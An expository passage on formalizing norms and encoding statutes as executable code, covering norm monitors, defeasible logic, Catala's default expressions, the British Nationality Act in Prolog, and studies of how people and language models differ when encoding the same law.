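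The definition requires the norms to permit at least one joint action at all times. This rules out the earlier ambulance dilemma, in which car A may neither stay nor move, so the designer has to resolve such conflicts in advance.

Huang and colleagues also report how hard it is to design such a system or to join one:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there a static system that achieves a given goal? | NP-complete: a proposed answer is quick to check, but finding one may be slow |
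| Is there a dynamic system that achieves it? | EXPTIME-complete: the time needed can grow exponentially |
| Will a newcomer always work out which of several known systems is in force, however it acts? | Polynomial time |
| Could a newcomer work it out by choosing its actions well? | PSPACE-complete: the known methods can take exponential time |

In one example, a newcomer has to find out whether a producer serves customers in rotation or in order of request. If all customers ask constantly, both systems produce the same sequence, so the newcomer cannot tell them apart by watching. It can tell them apart by cancelling its request and asking again, if it is able to. These difficulties arise when someone designs the system or joins it. Once the two functions exist, keeping track of the normative state takes one lookup per step.

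### Preventing violations or punishing them

Huang and colleagues treat forbidden actions as impossible, an approach called regimentation. A regimented car would not respond to the accelerator while a ban on proceeding was active. The alternative is to let agents violate norms and then impose sanctions, so the car could drive on but its owner would face a fine.

Regimentation works best for digital actions, such as a refund that the hotel's software can refuse to process. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that a system can block a forbidden command but cannot make a forbidden physical state impossible. For example, a car on ice may slide past the bus even with its accelerator disabled. Timing also limits regimentation, because a fast car ten meters from the bus when the red lights come on cannot stop in time, whatever its software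 forbids. More generally, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues observe in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm that is enforceable in theory may not be enforceable in practice.

Regimentation also prevents justified violations, and a mistake in the norm record can trap an agent. If the monitor missed the lights going off, a regimented car would keep waiting even though the road was empty. Sanctions let an agent judge when to break a norm, but they work only if the agent cares about the penalty and expects to be caught. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies sanctions among language-model agents, which can report each other and get an offender removed.

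### Planning with clashing instances

Two norms can coexist without clashing until certain instances of them overlap. According to Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, two obligations clash if they require incompatible actions in overlapping periods, and an obligation and a prohibition clash if one requires an action that the other forbids in an overlapping period.

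Their planner does not detect or resolve these clashes. It gives each possible plan a score and chooses one with the highest:

Utility = total value of the goals achieved − total penalties for the norm instances violated

In the ambulance case, the planner would compare the penalties for moving and staying and, other things being equal, choose the option with the smaller penalty. Unlike defeasible deontic logic without a ranking, the planner always reaches a decision, but only because someone has assigned a numerical penalty to every norm.

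Those numbers can lead to bad decisions. In Shams and colleagues' earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 points and requires a water supply. An agent that detects poison in the water must stop distributing it within two time units or lose 10 points. If stopping the water made the hospital goal unattainable, the agent would score 15 points more by continuing to distribute poisoned water. A larger penalty would fix this case, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

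Each norm in this model starts when the agent completes a particular action, such as detecting poison. An agent that never tests the water therefore has no duty to stop distributing it, and could skip the test to avoid the penalty. To prevent this, the designer would also have to make testing compulsory.

### Norms inherited from a wider context

Contracts usually rely on background law for whatever they leave out. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework*, reproduce this with nested contexts. A context is a group of agents with its own norms, and it inherits norms from the context around it. If the same facts activate an inner norm and an outer one, the inner activation defeats the outer one.

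In the outermost context of their example, when someone orders goods, the seller must deliver and the buyer must pay, both within two time units. A group of companies then signs a supply agreement that gives one member, Jim, five time units to deliver orders of more than 99 items. For an order of 150 items, Jim's special norm overrides the general one, so he has five time units to deliver. For an order of 50, the special norm isn't activated, so the general norm applies and he has two time units.

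The inner norm replaces the whole outer activation, including the parts that do not conflict with it. Jim's norm therefore has to repeat the buyer's duty to pay; otherwise, a customer who ordered 150 items would owe nothing. Even a local norm that only added a duty, such as notifying the warehouse of each order, would cancel the inherited duties to deliver and pay.

This priority suits contracts, which may depart from many default rules. It would be wrong for traffic law if it let a city override the Texas statute just by adopting its own school-bus rule.

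### Changing norms while the system runs

Designers can't foresee every situation, so they may need to revise norms at run time. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz call a revision a relaxation if fewer courses of events violate the new norms, and a strengthening if more do. They call any other revision an alteration.

In one example, cars on a 10-kilometer road may not exceed 15 km/h, but the operator wants every car off the road within 35 minutes. The trip takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h, so obeying the norm defeats its purpose. The operator could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic, or lift it after the first half of the road. Cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 would also help, by encouraging drivers to break the limit. The paper leaves open how a revision affects the existing normative system, which would include instances that are already active.

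A program could also search for a better norm using records of good and bad outcomes. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues prove that finding a conditional norm that every bad record violates and no good record does is NP-complete. So is finding such a norm within a given distance of the existing one. Sometimes no such norm exists. For example, no conditional norm separates a good record s₁, s₂, s₃ from a bad record s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃, because whether a record violates the norm cannot depend on how long s₁ lasted.

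### Monitors that miss events

This all assumes that the monitor receives the events it needs. Criado and Such study monitors that observe only some actions. These monitors can confirm that an agent has fulfilled an obligation if they observe the required action, but they can report a violation only if they know everything that the agents did. They can report that an agent has violated a prohibition if they observe the forbidden action, but confirming compliance requires complete knowledge. In all other cases the verdict is "unknown".

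The monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. In Criado and Such's example, three robots move between offices and may not enter an occupied one, and cameras cover only some corridors. No camera records robot 3 leaving office e, but a camera later records it leaving office a, so it must have moved from e to a. Robot 2 also moves unobserved, but the only two offices it could have entered were both occupied, so it must have violated the norm.

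In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, this reasoning found many more violations:

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from observed actions only | Violations detected with inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from a fast, approximate method. An exhaustive search for all possible combinations of moves takes exponential time and still misses some violations, so the monitor is not complete, meaning it is not guaranteed to find every violation. It is sound, meaning it never reports a violation that did not happen, as long as actions have predictable effects and only the agents' actions change the world. Those conditions are plausible for robots in a closed building but not for traffic.

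The school-bus rule can also make a monitor unsound. Suppose a camera on the bus records car A driving off at 30 seconds with the red lights flashing, but misses the bus driver's wave. An event-calculus monitor has no record of an event that ended the ban, so it treats the ban as still in force and wrongly reports a violation. Criado and Such's robots avoid this problem because their norm depends only on who is in which office at that moment, whereas the ban on proceeding persists until something ends it. The monitor could output "unknown" whenever it might have missed a wave, but it would then rarely report anyone for leaving too early.

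Another option is to monitor a different norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors*, show how to replace a norm with the best approximation that the available monitor can check perfectly. The bus camera could check "no car passes without stopping first". This would flag car B and not car A, but it would miss drivers who stop and then leave without a signal. Criado and Such object that changing the norm isn't always possible, as with laws and contracts. Police could still use the substitute to select recordings for an officer to review, without changing the statute.

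Adding observers helps only with some norms. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) describes a scheme in which agents pay each other in tokens for monitoring. In large enough systems, the scheme detects all accidental violations and makes deliberate ones as unlikely as the designer wants. But it covers only norms that forbid single actions or the states they produce. It does not cover the ban on car A proceeding, because whether the car may drive off depends on what happened earlier, including whether the bus driver waved.

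## How are statutes with exceptions and dates written as code?

A norm monitor can only check norms that someone has turned into formal records. Legislatures write statutes in prose, and may put a general rule in one section and its exceptions several pages later. Programmers have been translating statutes into code for decades, and a well-known early attempt covered British citizenship law.

### "Unless" in the British Nationality Act

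*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates most of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language based on if-then rules. Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The complete program has about 500 rules.

Section 11(1) of the act makes certain people British citizens, "subject to subsection (2)". Subsection (2) withholds citizenship from a person who meets some condition P unless another condition Q holds. The group encoded this with two rules:

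- x is prevented by 11(2) if P and not Q.
- x acquires citizenship under 11(1) if the general conditions hold and not [x is prevented by 11(2)].

Each "not" here is negation as failure, which means that "not Q" counts as true when every way of showing Q fails. This works for most exceptions, because the general rule should stand if nobody can show that an exception applies. But it relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. Sergot and colleagues warn that this assumption is unsafe if the program may be missing a relevant provision, as often happens in law.

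The method broke down on abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious encoding is "not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]". If both negations mean failure to prove, the program reasons as follows:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent.
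2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It treats this conclusion as the contrary having been shown and does not grant citizenship.

The drafters wanted the opposite result. The outer "not" should mean failure to prove, but the inner one should require evidence about the parents. Prolog had no such negation, so the group replaced the inner part with a positive condition that the baby has a known father and a known mother, neither of whom qualified. The resulting grant of citizenship is defeasible, meaning that the program withdraws its conclusion if the parents are later identified and neither qualified. The act makes no provision for this possibility.

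The first version concluded only that "x is a British citizen", with no date or section. But section 1(3) depends on which subsection made someone a citizen, so the group changed the conclusion to "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section z". Another rule applies the inertia of the event calculus, so that the person remains a citizen on every later date while alive, unless they have ceased to be one in between.

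Some phrases have no direct translation into Prolog. One clause covers a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". The group wrote separate rules for people who had died, and had to work out all the conditions that the drafters had avoided listing. The Secretary of State may extend a 12-month limit to six years, so a second rule applies only if the Secretary decides to extend it. For vague terms, the program gives a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", and someone else must judge Peter's character.

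### Keeping the code in the shape of the statute

Encoders usually try to give each provision its own piece of code. Sergot and colleagues argue that a program that resembles the statute in this way is easier to trust and easier to maintain when the law changes. If the Texas Legislature added a third branch to the separate-roadway exception, for example, a programmer who had written the exception as one rule would change only that rule. If the code instead repeated "and the bus is not on a separate roadway" in the duty to stop, the ban on proceeding and the fine, the programmer would have to find and change all three.

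A statute states the general case first and modifies it later. This order is hard to follow in ordinary programming languages, where a programmer typically tests the most specific case first and ends with a catch-all. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows the statute's order. A programmer and a lawyer write each Catala file together, alternating between paragraphs of law and the code for each. The base case and its exceptions can appear in different parts of the code, as they do in the legal text (*CUTECat*, 2024).

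In the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers instead write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers work from it, often without looking at the statute. The specification is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

Working through the provisions one by one can also expose errors that tests miss. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the 27 articles of the Social Security Code that govern French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Their program gave the same results as the official online simulator on their test cases. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it left out the rule that the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's developers then fixed the error.

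Even when code mirrors the statute's text, an amendment can require changes to other rules. Under section 47 of the British act, children can become legitimate when their parents marry, so a child can gain a legal father years after birth. To handle this, the encoders had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that used it. In their experience, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

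The encoder also has to choose which document to follow. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a program for Schedule 1-A, a US tax form for deductions such as those for tips and overtime pay. The program has a separate function for each intermediate amount, which makes it easy to check against the form, but any errors in how the form states the law will carry over into the program.

It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one comparison sign in a Catala program, so that it would apply the rule backwards, and showed it to 18 law students who had never programmed. By the end of the session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of those seven had missed the error. The researchers considered this result encouraging after a two-hour introduction. They also produced a computer-checked proof that a key step in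 translating Catala into ordinary code is correct, but such a proof cannot rule out a misreading of the statute.

### Catala's default expression

Catala's central construct is the default expression:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, j is the justification (the condition of the general rule), and c is the consequence. The program evaluates the exceptions first.

| Exceptions that yield a value | Justification | Result |
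|---|---|---|
| None | True | The consequence c |
| None | False | Empty: the expression yields nothing |
| Exactly one | Not evaluated | The value of that exception |
| Two or more | Not evaluated | A conflict error, which stops the program |

An exception can be a default expression with its own exceptions. If it evaluates to empty, the exception does not apply, and the program goes on to evaluate the enclosing expression.

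Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. People who sell their main home pay no income tax on the gain, up to a cap of $250,000. The cap is $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. In simplified form:

cap = ⟨ ⟨ | qualifying joint return :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

Suppose that the gain is $400,000 and the sellers meet the general requirements.

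- **A single owner.** The inner justification is false, so the exception is empty. The outer justification is always true, so the cap is $250,000 and the owner pays tax on $150,000.
- **A qualifying couple.** The exception yields $500,000. As the only exception with a value, it sets the cap, and the couple pays no tax on the gain.
- **The same couple, with a programming error.** In Catala, the programmer marks the higher cap with the keyword "exception". Without that keyword, the program contains two definitions of the cap with equal standing. Both apply to the couple, so the program stops with a conflict error.

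The compiler accepts the faulty program, which still gives the right answer for single owners. The error appears only when someone enters a qualifying couple. *CUTECat* applies concolic execution to such programs, which generates inputs that drive a program down its different paths, so that a developer can find the conflict before it affects a taxpayer.

### Why a conflict differs from a ranking

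In defeasible deontic logic, the superiority relation can rank any two conflicting rules. Catala ranks an exception above the rule it modifies, but does not rank exceptions to the same rule against each other. An early version could rank them while the program ran. Merigoux and colleagues dropped this feature because it made the language nearly impossible to explain, and the French and American statutes they had looked at did not need it.

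A mistaken ranking is harder to detect than a conflict, because the program returns a wrong answer that looks like any other instead of an error identifying the definitions that clash. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a clash as either a programming error or a fatal flaw in the law.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) gives each outcome a legal meaning. A value is a definite legal conclusion, a conflict is an ambiguity that someone has to resolve by judgment, and an empty result is a gap in the statute. But a conflict can also come from how the statute was encoded, as the school-bus rule shows. Suppose an encoder writes the two branches of the separate-roadway exception as two exceptions to the duty to stop. A bus on a controlled-access highway can be both on a different roadway and in a loading zone that pedestrians may not cross to. Both exceptions then yield "no duty to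 stop". Under the 2021 definition this is a conflict, because the program counts how many exceptions have a value and does not compare the values. The statute is not ambiguous here, and the encoder can fix the problem by joining the two branches with "or".

Stopping is also a better response in an office than on a road. A tax office can pass a case with conflicting rules to a lawyer, but a car that has stopped for a school bus with an ambulance approaching from behind must act immediately, so its designers would need a fallback for any conflict they had not foreseen.

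Other legal languages handle missing or disputed information differently. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes two. PROLEG gives conclusions a default value even without evidence, which suits questions about who bears the burden of proof. s(LAW) returns several answers, one for each way of resolving an ambiguity. For the broken-down bus whose passengers are changing vehicles, it could report that drivers must stop if this counts as discharging students and need not stop if it does not. L4, which *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) lists alongside Catala, has defeasible semantics, so exceptions can override its rules.

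### Dates

A program needs an exact definition of a statutory period such as "two years". Section 121 requires the seller to have owned the home, and lived in it, for a total of two years each during the five years before the sale. The version of Catala that Merigoux and colleagues describe has no built-in year, so the encoder has to write 730 days, relying on a tax regulation that sets a year at 365 days for this purpose. The encoder also has to determine whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap. The program stores them as separate lists because they don't have to. Someone who rented and lived in a house for two years, then bought it and let it to others for two years before selling, meets both requirements.

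The way code handles leap years can decide a case. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, used Catala to encode a Dutch rule under which an insolvency practitioner can undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. For some transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes that those involved knew of the harm. If the bankruptcy falls on February 29, the previous year has no matching date. Boven and colleagues round down to February 28, so the presumption covers one more day than if they had rounded up to March 1.

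Some provisions require the program to apply a rule as of an earlier date. A widow who sells the home within two years of her husband's death keeps the $500,000 cap if the couple met the conditions for it immediately before he died. The code for those conditions needs a date as input so that the program can check them as of the day before the death as well as the day of the sale.

Catala can calculate with dates, but it does not track a duty over time as the event calculus does. Applying it to the school-bus rule would require another program to supply the current facts at every moment and record that the bus driver had waved. Heydari and Leowald propose extending Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and operators for time.

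### Recording overrides, dates and rival readings

LegalRuleML, the standard introduced at the start, is a format for storing and exchanging rules, so a separate program is needed to draw conclusions from them. According to *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), it attaches information about defeasibility, overrides and temporal scope to each rule.

To write an override in LegalRuleML, an encoder names two rules and specifies which one prevails, like the entry n2 > n1 in defeasible deontic logic. The encoder can also attach dates to a rule's legal status, including when the rule came into force and when it ceased to be in force. For the Texas rule on bus warning lights, the versions before and after the 2021 amendment would each have an entry with its own dates. Working out the effects of abrogation and annulment still requires a logic for reasoning about changes in the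 law.

The standard also lets encoders group several formalizations of the same provision as alternatives. One version of the school-bus rule could count amber lights as part of the visual signal, while another could count only red lights. A program that uses the file has to select one version, for example the one a court has adopted.

Kaewsawee and colleagues used language models to turn a university's policies into 443 machine-readable rules, with 12 overrides between them. One kind of exception lets the registrar waive a course prerequisite in cases of hardship. Their system stores the overrides but leaves applying them to a later program. Until someone adds that program, an automatic check could report a student for lacking a prerequisite that the registrar had waived.

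### Where governments use executable law

Governments have long implemented tax and benefit law in software, but mostly in languages designed for other purposes or for a single agency. Merigoux and colleagues report that France calculated its income tax with a system designed in 1990. It had 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 lines of hand-written C, which only a few experts could maintain.

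Languages that follow the legal text are newer in government. Boven and colleagues cite two Dutch initiatives, RegelRecht and RegelSpraak, as practical examples of executable law, and note that Dutch private law and insolvency law remain largely unexplored. Catala is a research project, according to *package catala*, the documentation from Inria, the French institute that develops it.

Tax and benefits were the first areas of law to be written as code because their rules mostly combine amounts, dates and categories that other rules define. Once someone has entered the sale price and the dates, little in section 121 is open to dispute. The section is difficult because it has many layers of exceptions, which a program handles more reliably than a person does. Translating it into code is still slow, and four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered only about 15% of it.

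Some conditions in the Dutch insolvency rule require judgment. Boven and colleagues give the example of a director who sells the company car to himself months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he says he made to the company. The program can calculate whether the sale fell within the year before the bankruptcy, but not whether it harmed the other creditors, because that requires comparing what happened with what would most likely have happened without the sale. Whether the director acted voluntarily and should have foreseen the harm also depends on how courts have decided similar cases.

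The encoders therefore made these questions yes-or-no inputs, which language models answer using past judgments. In a test on ten cases, the combined system handled most criteria reasonably well but had difficulty determining who knew of the harm. Even correct Catala code can give the wrong result if one of those inputs is wrong. Writing more rules would not necessarily help, because encoders can disagree about what a vague provision requires.

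The penalty for passing a school bus also requires both calculation and judgment. A program can use the dates and any previous conviction to determine which range of fines applies, but under the statute, the court chooses the amount within that range.

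## Do different people and models encode the same rule the same way?

Two people who encode the same statute rarely write identical code, but many of the differences are harmless. One programmer may write that a driver must stop "unless the roadways are separate or the bus is in an exempt loading zone", while another splits this into two "unless" clauses, and every driver still gets the same answer. Other small differences change outcomes. The school-bus rule joins its three termination conditions with "or". In six of the eight possible combinations of those conditions, replacing "or" with "and" changes whether a waiting car may leave. Comparing the text of two encodings can therefore give a very different impression from comparing their decisions, and researchers have done both.

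### Speeding tickets for one commute

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest norms to encode, because a program only has to compare two numbers. In a 2013 conference paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The data, described in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), were speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and realistic speed limits that the researchers had put together by hand.

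One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while at least one other group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Participants in one experiment all had the same data, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Strict-ish liability?*. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip. The route had at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

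The spread arose partly because the programmers had to decide when a single violation starts and ends. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and a car's sensor records these speeds, one second apart: 49, 52, 53, 49, 51, 51, 58, 49. The numbers are invented, but the first two rules in the table are options the researchers describe.

| How the program counts violations | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is a violation | 5 |
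| An unbroken run of readings above the limit is one violation | 2 |
| A violation ends only after two readings in a row at or below the limit | 1 |
| Only readings more than 10 mph above the limit count | 0 |

Under the first rule, the number of tickets also depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. A sensor that took two readings a second would roughly double the fines for the same driving, while the number of unbroken runs would change little. The ban on proceeding past a school bus raises the same problem. If car A creeps forward for four seconds, a monitor that checks the ban once a second could record four violations or one, and section 545.066 does not specify how to count them.

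The programmers' results also differed because some enforced every excess, while others followed what they took to be the law's intent and ignored small ones. Ars Technica notes that police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit. Some tolerance makes practical sense, because the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. But a programmer who adds a tolerance changes what the norm forbids, and a legislature might not want a programmer to make that decision. By contrast, a programmer who counts violations has to choose some rule for when one ends.

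The experiment measured outcomes, since a ticket is a decision about a driver. But it covered only one car on one route, and the programmers had no legal training. A range shows only the extremes, so a few unusual programs could account for much of the gap. According to Robohub, when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

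### Three legally trained coders

Legal training and a shared vocabulary might lead people to encode rules more similarly. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic (DDL). The three had already worked together on a project to encode legislation. They coded independently for up to 7.5 hours in each of two weeks.

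| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Four exceptions to infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting | Three sections on the nature of copyright, the works it covers and infringement |
| Preparation | No contact between the coders | A two-hour meeting to agree on key terms |
| Average similarity of the encoded rules | 4.27% | 57.64% |

These terms are what DDL users call atoms, the basic statements from which they build rules. Suppose one coder writes "fair dealing for research" as a single atom and another writes "dealing", "fair" and "for research" as three. Both may have understood the exception the same way, but their rules have almost nothing in common. A similarity of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the coders disagreed about the law.

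Differences in naming cause trouble only when someone combines the programs, because a prover treats two names for the same fact as two unrelated facts. For example, if one coder's rule concludes "fair dealing for research" and another's requires "research exception applies", the first rule's conclusion never triggers the second rule.

Witt and colleagues attribute the increase in similarity to manual and automated validation, which checks that code follows the programming language and the team's conventions. The figures aren't enough to determine how much each measure contributed. In the second week, the coders had another week of practice and worked on different provisions, which may have been easier to encode consistently. There were also only three coders, and so only three pairs to compare. A stronger test would give the same provisions to two larger groups and let only one of them agree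 on terms beforehand.

Similarity between the rules also doesn't show that they are right. Witt and colleagues found that, even after validation, the coders still differed in how they interpreted the statute, for example where sentence structure was ambiguous or a list was introduced by "includes". A coder who treats such a list as complete will exclude cases that the statute covers, and a syntax checker won't catch the error. Witt and colleagues therefore add a second stage, "legal alignment", in which lawyers compare the code with the statute's text, context and purpose and with court decisions. The lawyers would also have to add the case law at this stage, because the coders were told to encode only the provisions.

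### Does a lawyer on the team help?

Mistakes in encoded law can affect many people at once. Legal errors in "robodebt", an automated Australian system for recovering welfare payments, led the government to demand hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. Witt and colleagues report that the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Two common recommendations for avoiding such failures are to encode only clear, determinate laws and to put legal experts on the development team.

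Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested the second recommendation with a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code that has both determinate and indeterminate parts. Fifteen teams had to build a tool that asks members of the public about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. Five teams consisted of a single computer scientist, four consisted of two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers analyzed over 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and versions of the code.

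Most of the tools, including those from teams with a legal expert, gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors. Escher and colleagues attribute this to a divide between two ways of reasoning. Computer scientists learn to work within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh economic, moral and political considerations as well. The teams had no method for combining the two, so a law student's knowledge often didn't make it into the code.

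This study of outcomes reveals a problem that comparing encoders with each other would miss. If most teams encode the law too strictly, two tools can agree on a case and both be wrong. An agent that applied these encodings might appear consistent while refusing people something the law allows.

Lawyers may still be useful despite this result. Six mixed teams are too few to measure a modest improvement, the analysis was qualitative, and the legal experts were students working to a short deadline. Escher and colleagues argue that real projects often have similar conditions, with tight schedules and staff trained in only one of the two fields. They add that the developers of robodebt could have followed standards that lawyers and officials had proposed, but preferred a design that saved the government money.

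### Language models as translators

Encoding law by hand is also slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. They mention serious concerns about burnout and cite a recent experiment that confirmed the rate. At that speed, a 200-page regulation would take one person 40 to 50 working days.

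Horner and colleagues tried to speed this up by having language models translate Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into DDL. They tested three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3) and five designed for step-by-step reasoning (OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-R1). A model first splits the Code into short passages. For each passage, a model defines the atoms, works out the if-then structure, identifies obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and writes the rules.

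The evaluation asks whether the rules cover the whole passage and then puts five questions to each rule:

1. Is the syntax valid?
2. Does the rule mean what the text means?
3. Is it correctly labeled as an obligation, permission or prohibition?
4. Are its conditions appropriate?
5. Are its atoms clearly named and, where appropriate, reused?

A rule that fails one question automatically fails the later ones. The score for a passage is the average share of questions that its rules pass, and it is halved if the rules leave out part of the text.

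Under one passage, a phone company may close a customer's complaint if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three clauses, and otherwise it may not. The table applies the scoring method to three encodings, assuming they have no other faults. The last two columns show whether each encoding forbids the company from closing a complaint.

| Encoding | Score | Record shows no consent and no compliance | Record does not mention consent or compliance |
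|---|---|---|---|
| Four permissions, no ban | 0.50 | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Four permissions, and a ban that applies if there is no consent and no compliance | 0.92 | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Four permissions, and a ban that applies to every complaint | 1.00 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Horner and colleagues mark down the second encoding because its ban has unnecessary conditions. With complete records, these conditions are only a matter of style, but they can change the outcome when a record is missing. DDL applies a rule only when it has proved all the rule's conditions, and a missing record doesn't prove that the customer refused consent. The ban then wouldn't apply, and the company could close a complaint because nobody had written down what the customer wanted. With the simple ban, the complaint stays open until someone shows that a permission applies.

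The scores therefore mix differences of notation with differences of outcome. A rule with an unclear name fails one question out of five, though the name may never affect a decision. The first encoding omits the ban and still gets half marks. Horner and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only perfect passages, but a bad name lowers it as much as a missing ban does.

The researchers describe the agreement between the models' rules and those written by experts as promising. However, the experiments covered only three subsections of one code, and the researchers had tailored the prompt to those subsections. They told the models that most rules would need an atom for "complaint" and included worked examples from the same chapter, so a model would have less help with an unfamiliar statute.

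Horner and colleagues also found that the same model could give different answers to the same request, even with its randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, which are meant to make the output repeatable. A language model may therefore encode the same rule differently from one run to the next. This is manageable if someone checks one version and keeps using it, but an agent that translated the statute again for each case could apply different rules to drivers in identical situations.

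### Finding the cases on which encodings differ

Vernie and Grabmair devised a way to ignore notation and compare decisions directly. They applied it to ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, in four steps:

1. Each of nine language models turned each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, with a single legal consequence at the top, such as "this AI practice is prohibited".
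2. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the conditions in different trees that expressed the same legal concept.
3. For each pair of trees, a solver searched for every combination of shared conditions on which the two gave different answers.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a selection of these combinations into short factual scenarios for a lawyer to assess.

The school-bus rule shows what the third step produces. Suppose that encoding A counts both amber and red lights as the visual signal, and encoding B counts only red. Write p for "the car is approaching", h for "the bus has halted for a student", r for "the red lights are on", m for "the amber lights are on" and x for "an exception applies". The duty to stop is then:

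- Encoding A: p ∧ h ∧ (r ∨ m) ∧ ¬x
- Encoding B: p ∧ h ∧ r ∧ ¬x

Encodings A and B disagree exactly when p ∧ h ∧ m ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬x is true. This happens between 8 and 10 seconds in the timeline, when the bus has halted with only its amber lights flashing. The combination is minimal, since without any one of its five parts it would also cover cases where A and B agree. Vernie and Grabmair call such a combination an edge case. If two encodings differ only in notation and the matching is correct, the solver finds no edge cases.

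The nine models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Large 3, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Their 90 trees formed 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs whose trees shared so few concepts that there was little to compare. In about half of the other 304 pairs, the two trees gave the same answer in every case.

Trees with similar structure were not much more likely to give the same results. Among the quarter of pairs with the most shared structure, only 42% were fully equivalent, and the amount of shared structure was almost unrelated to the number of edge cases (rank correlation 0.09). A reviewer who found the same concepts in two encodings would therefore learn little about whether they lead to the same decisions.

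The figure of one half counts two trees as different even if they disagree on only one unusual combination, and some of the combinations are rather contrived. The method does not estimate how often two encodings would disagree about the cases that courts or companies actually see.

The models also differed in how often they disagreed with the others, from 32% of pairs for Qwen 3.5 to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vernie and Grabmair stress that these rates do not rank the models by quality. If only one model read a provision correctly, it would disagree with all the others.

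Two of the scenarios show why encodings of the same rule can disagree. In the first, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits such systems but makes an exception that mentions law enforcement. The trees of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 treat law enforcement as an exception in its own right, so they do not classify the system as prohibited. The trees of Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 also require that the police acquired the data lawfully, and they classify it as prohibited. Legal commentators disagree about the structure of this exception too, so the split points to a question that a court or legislature has to settle.

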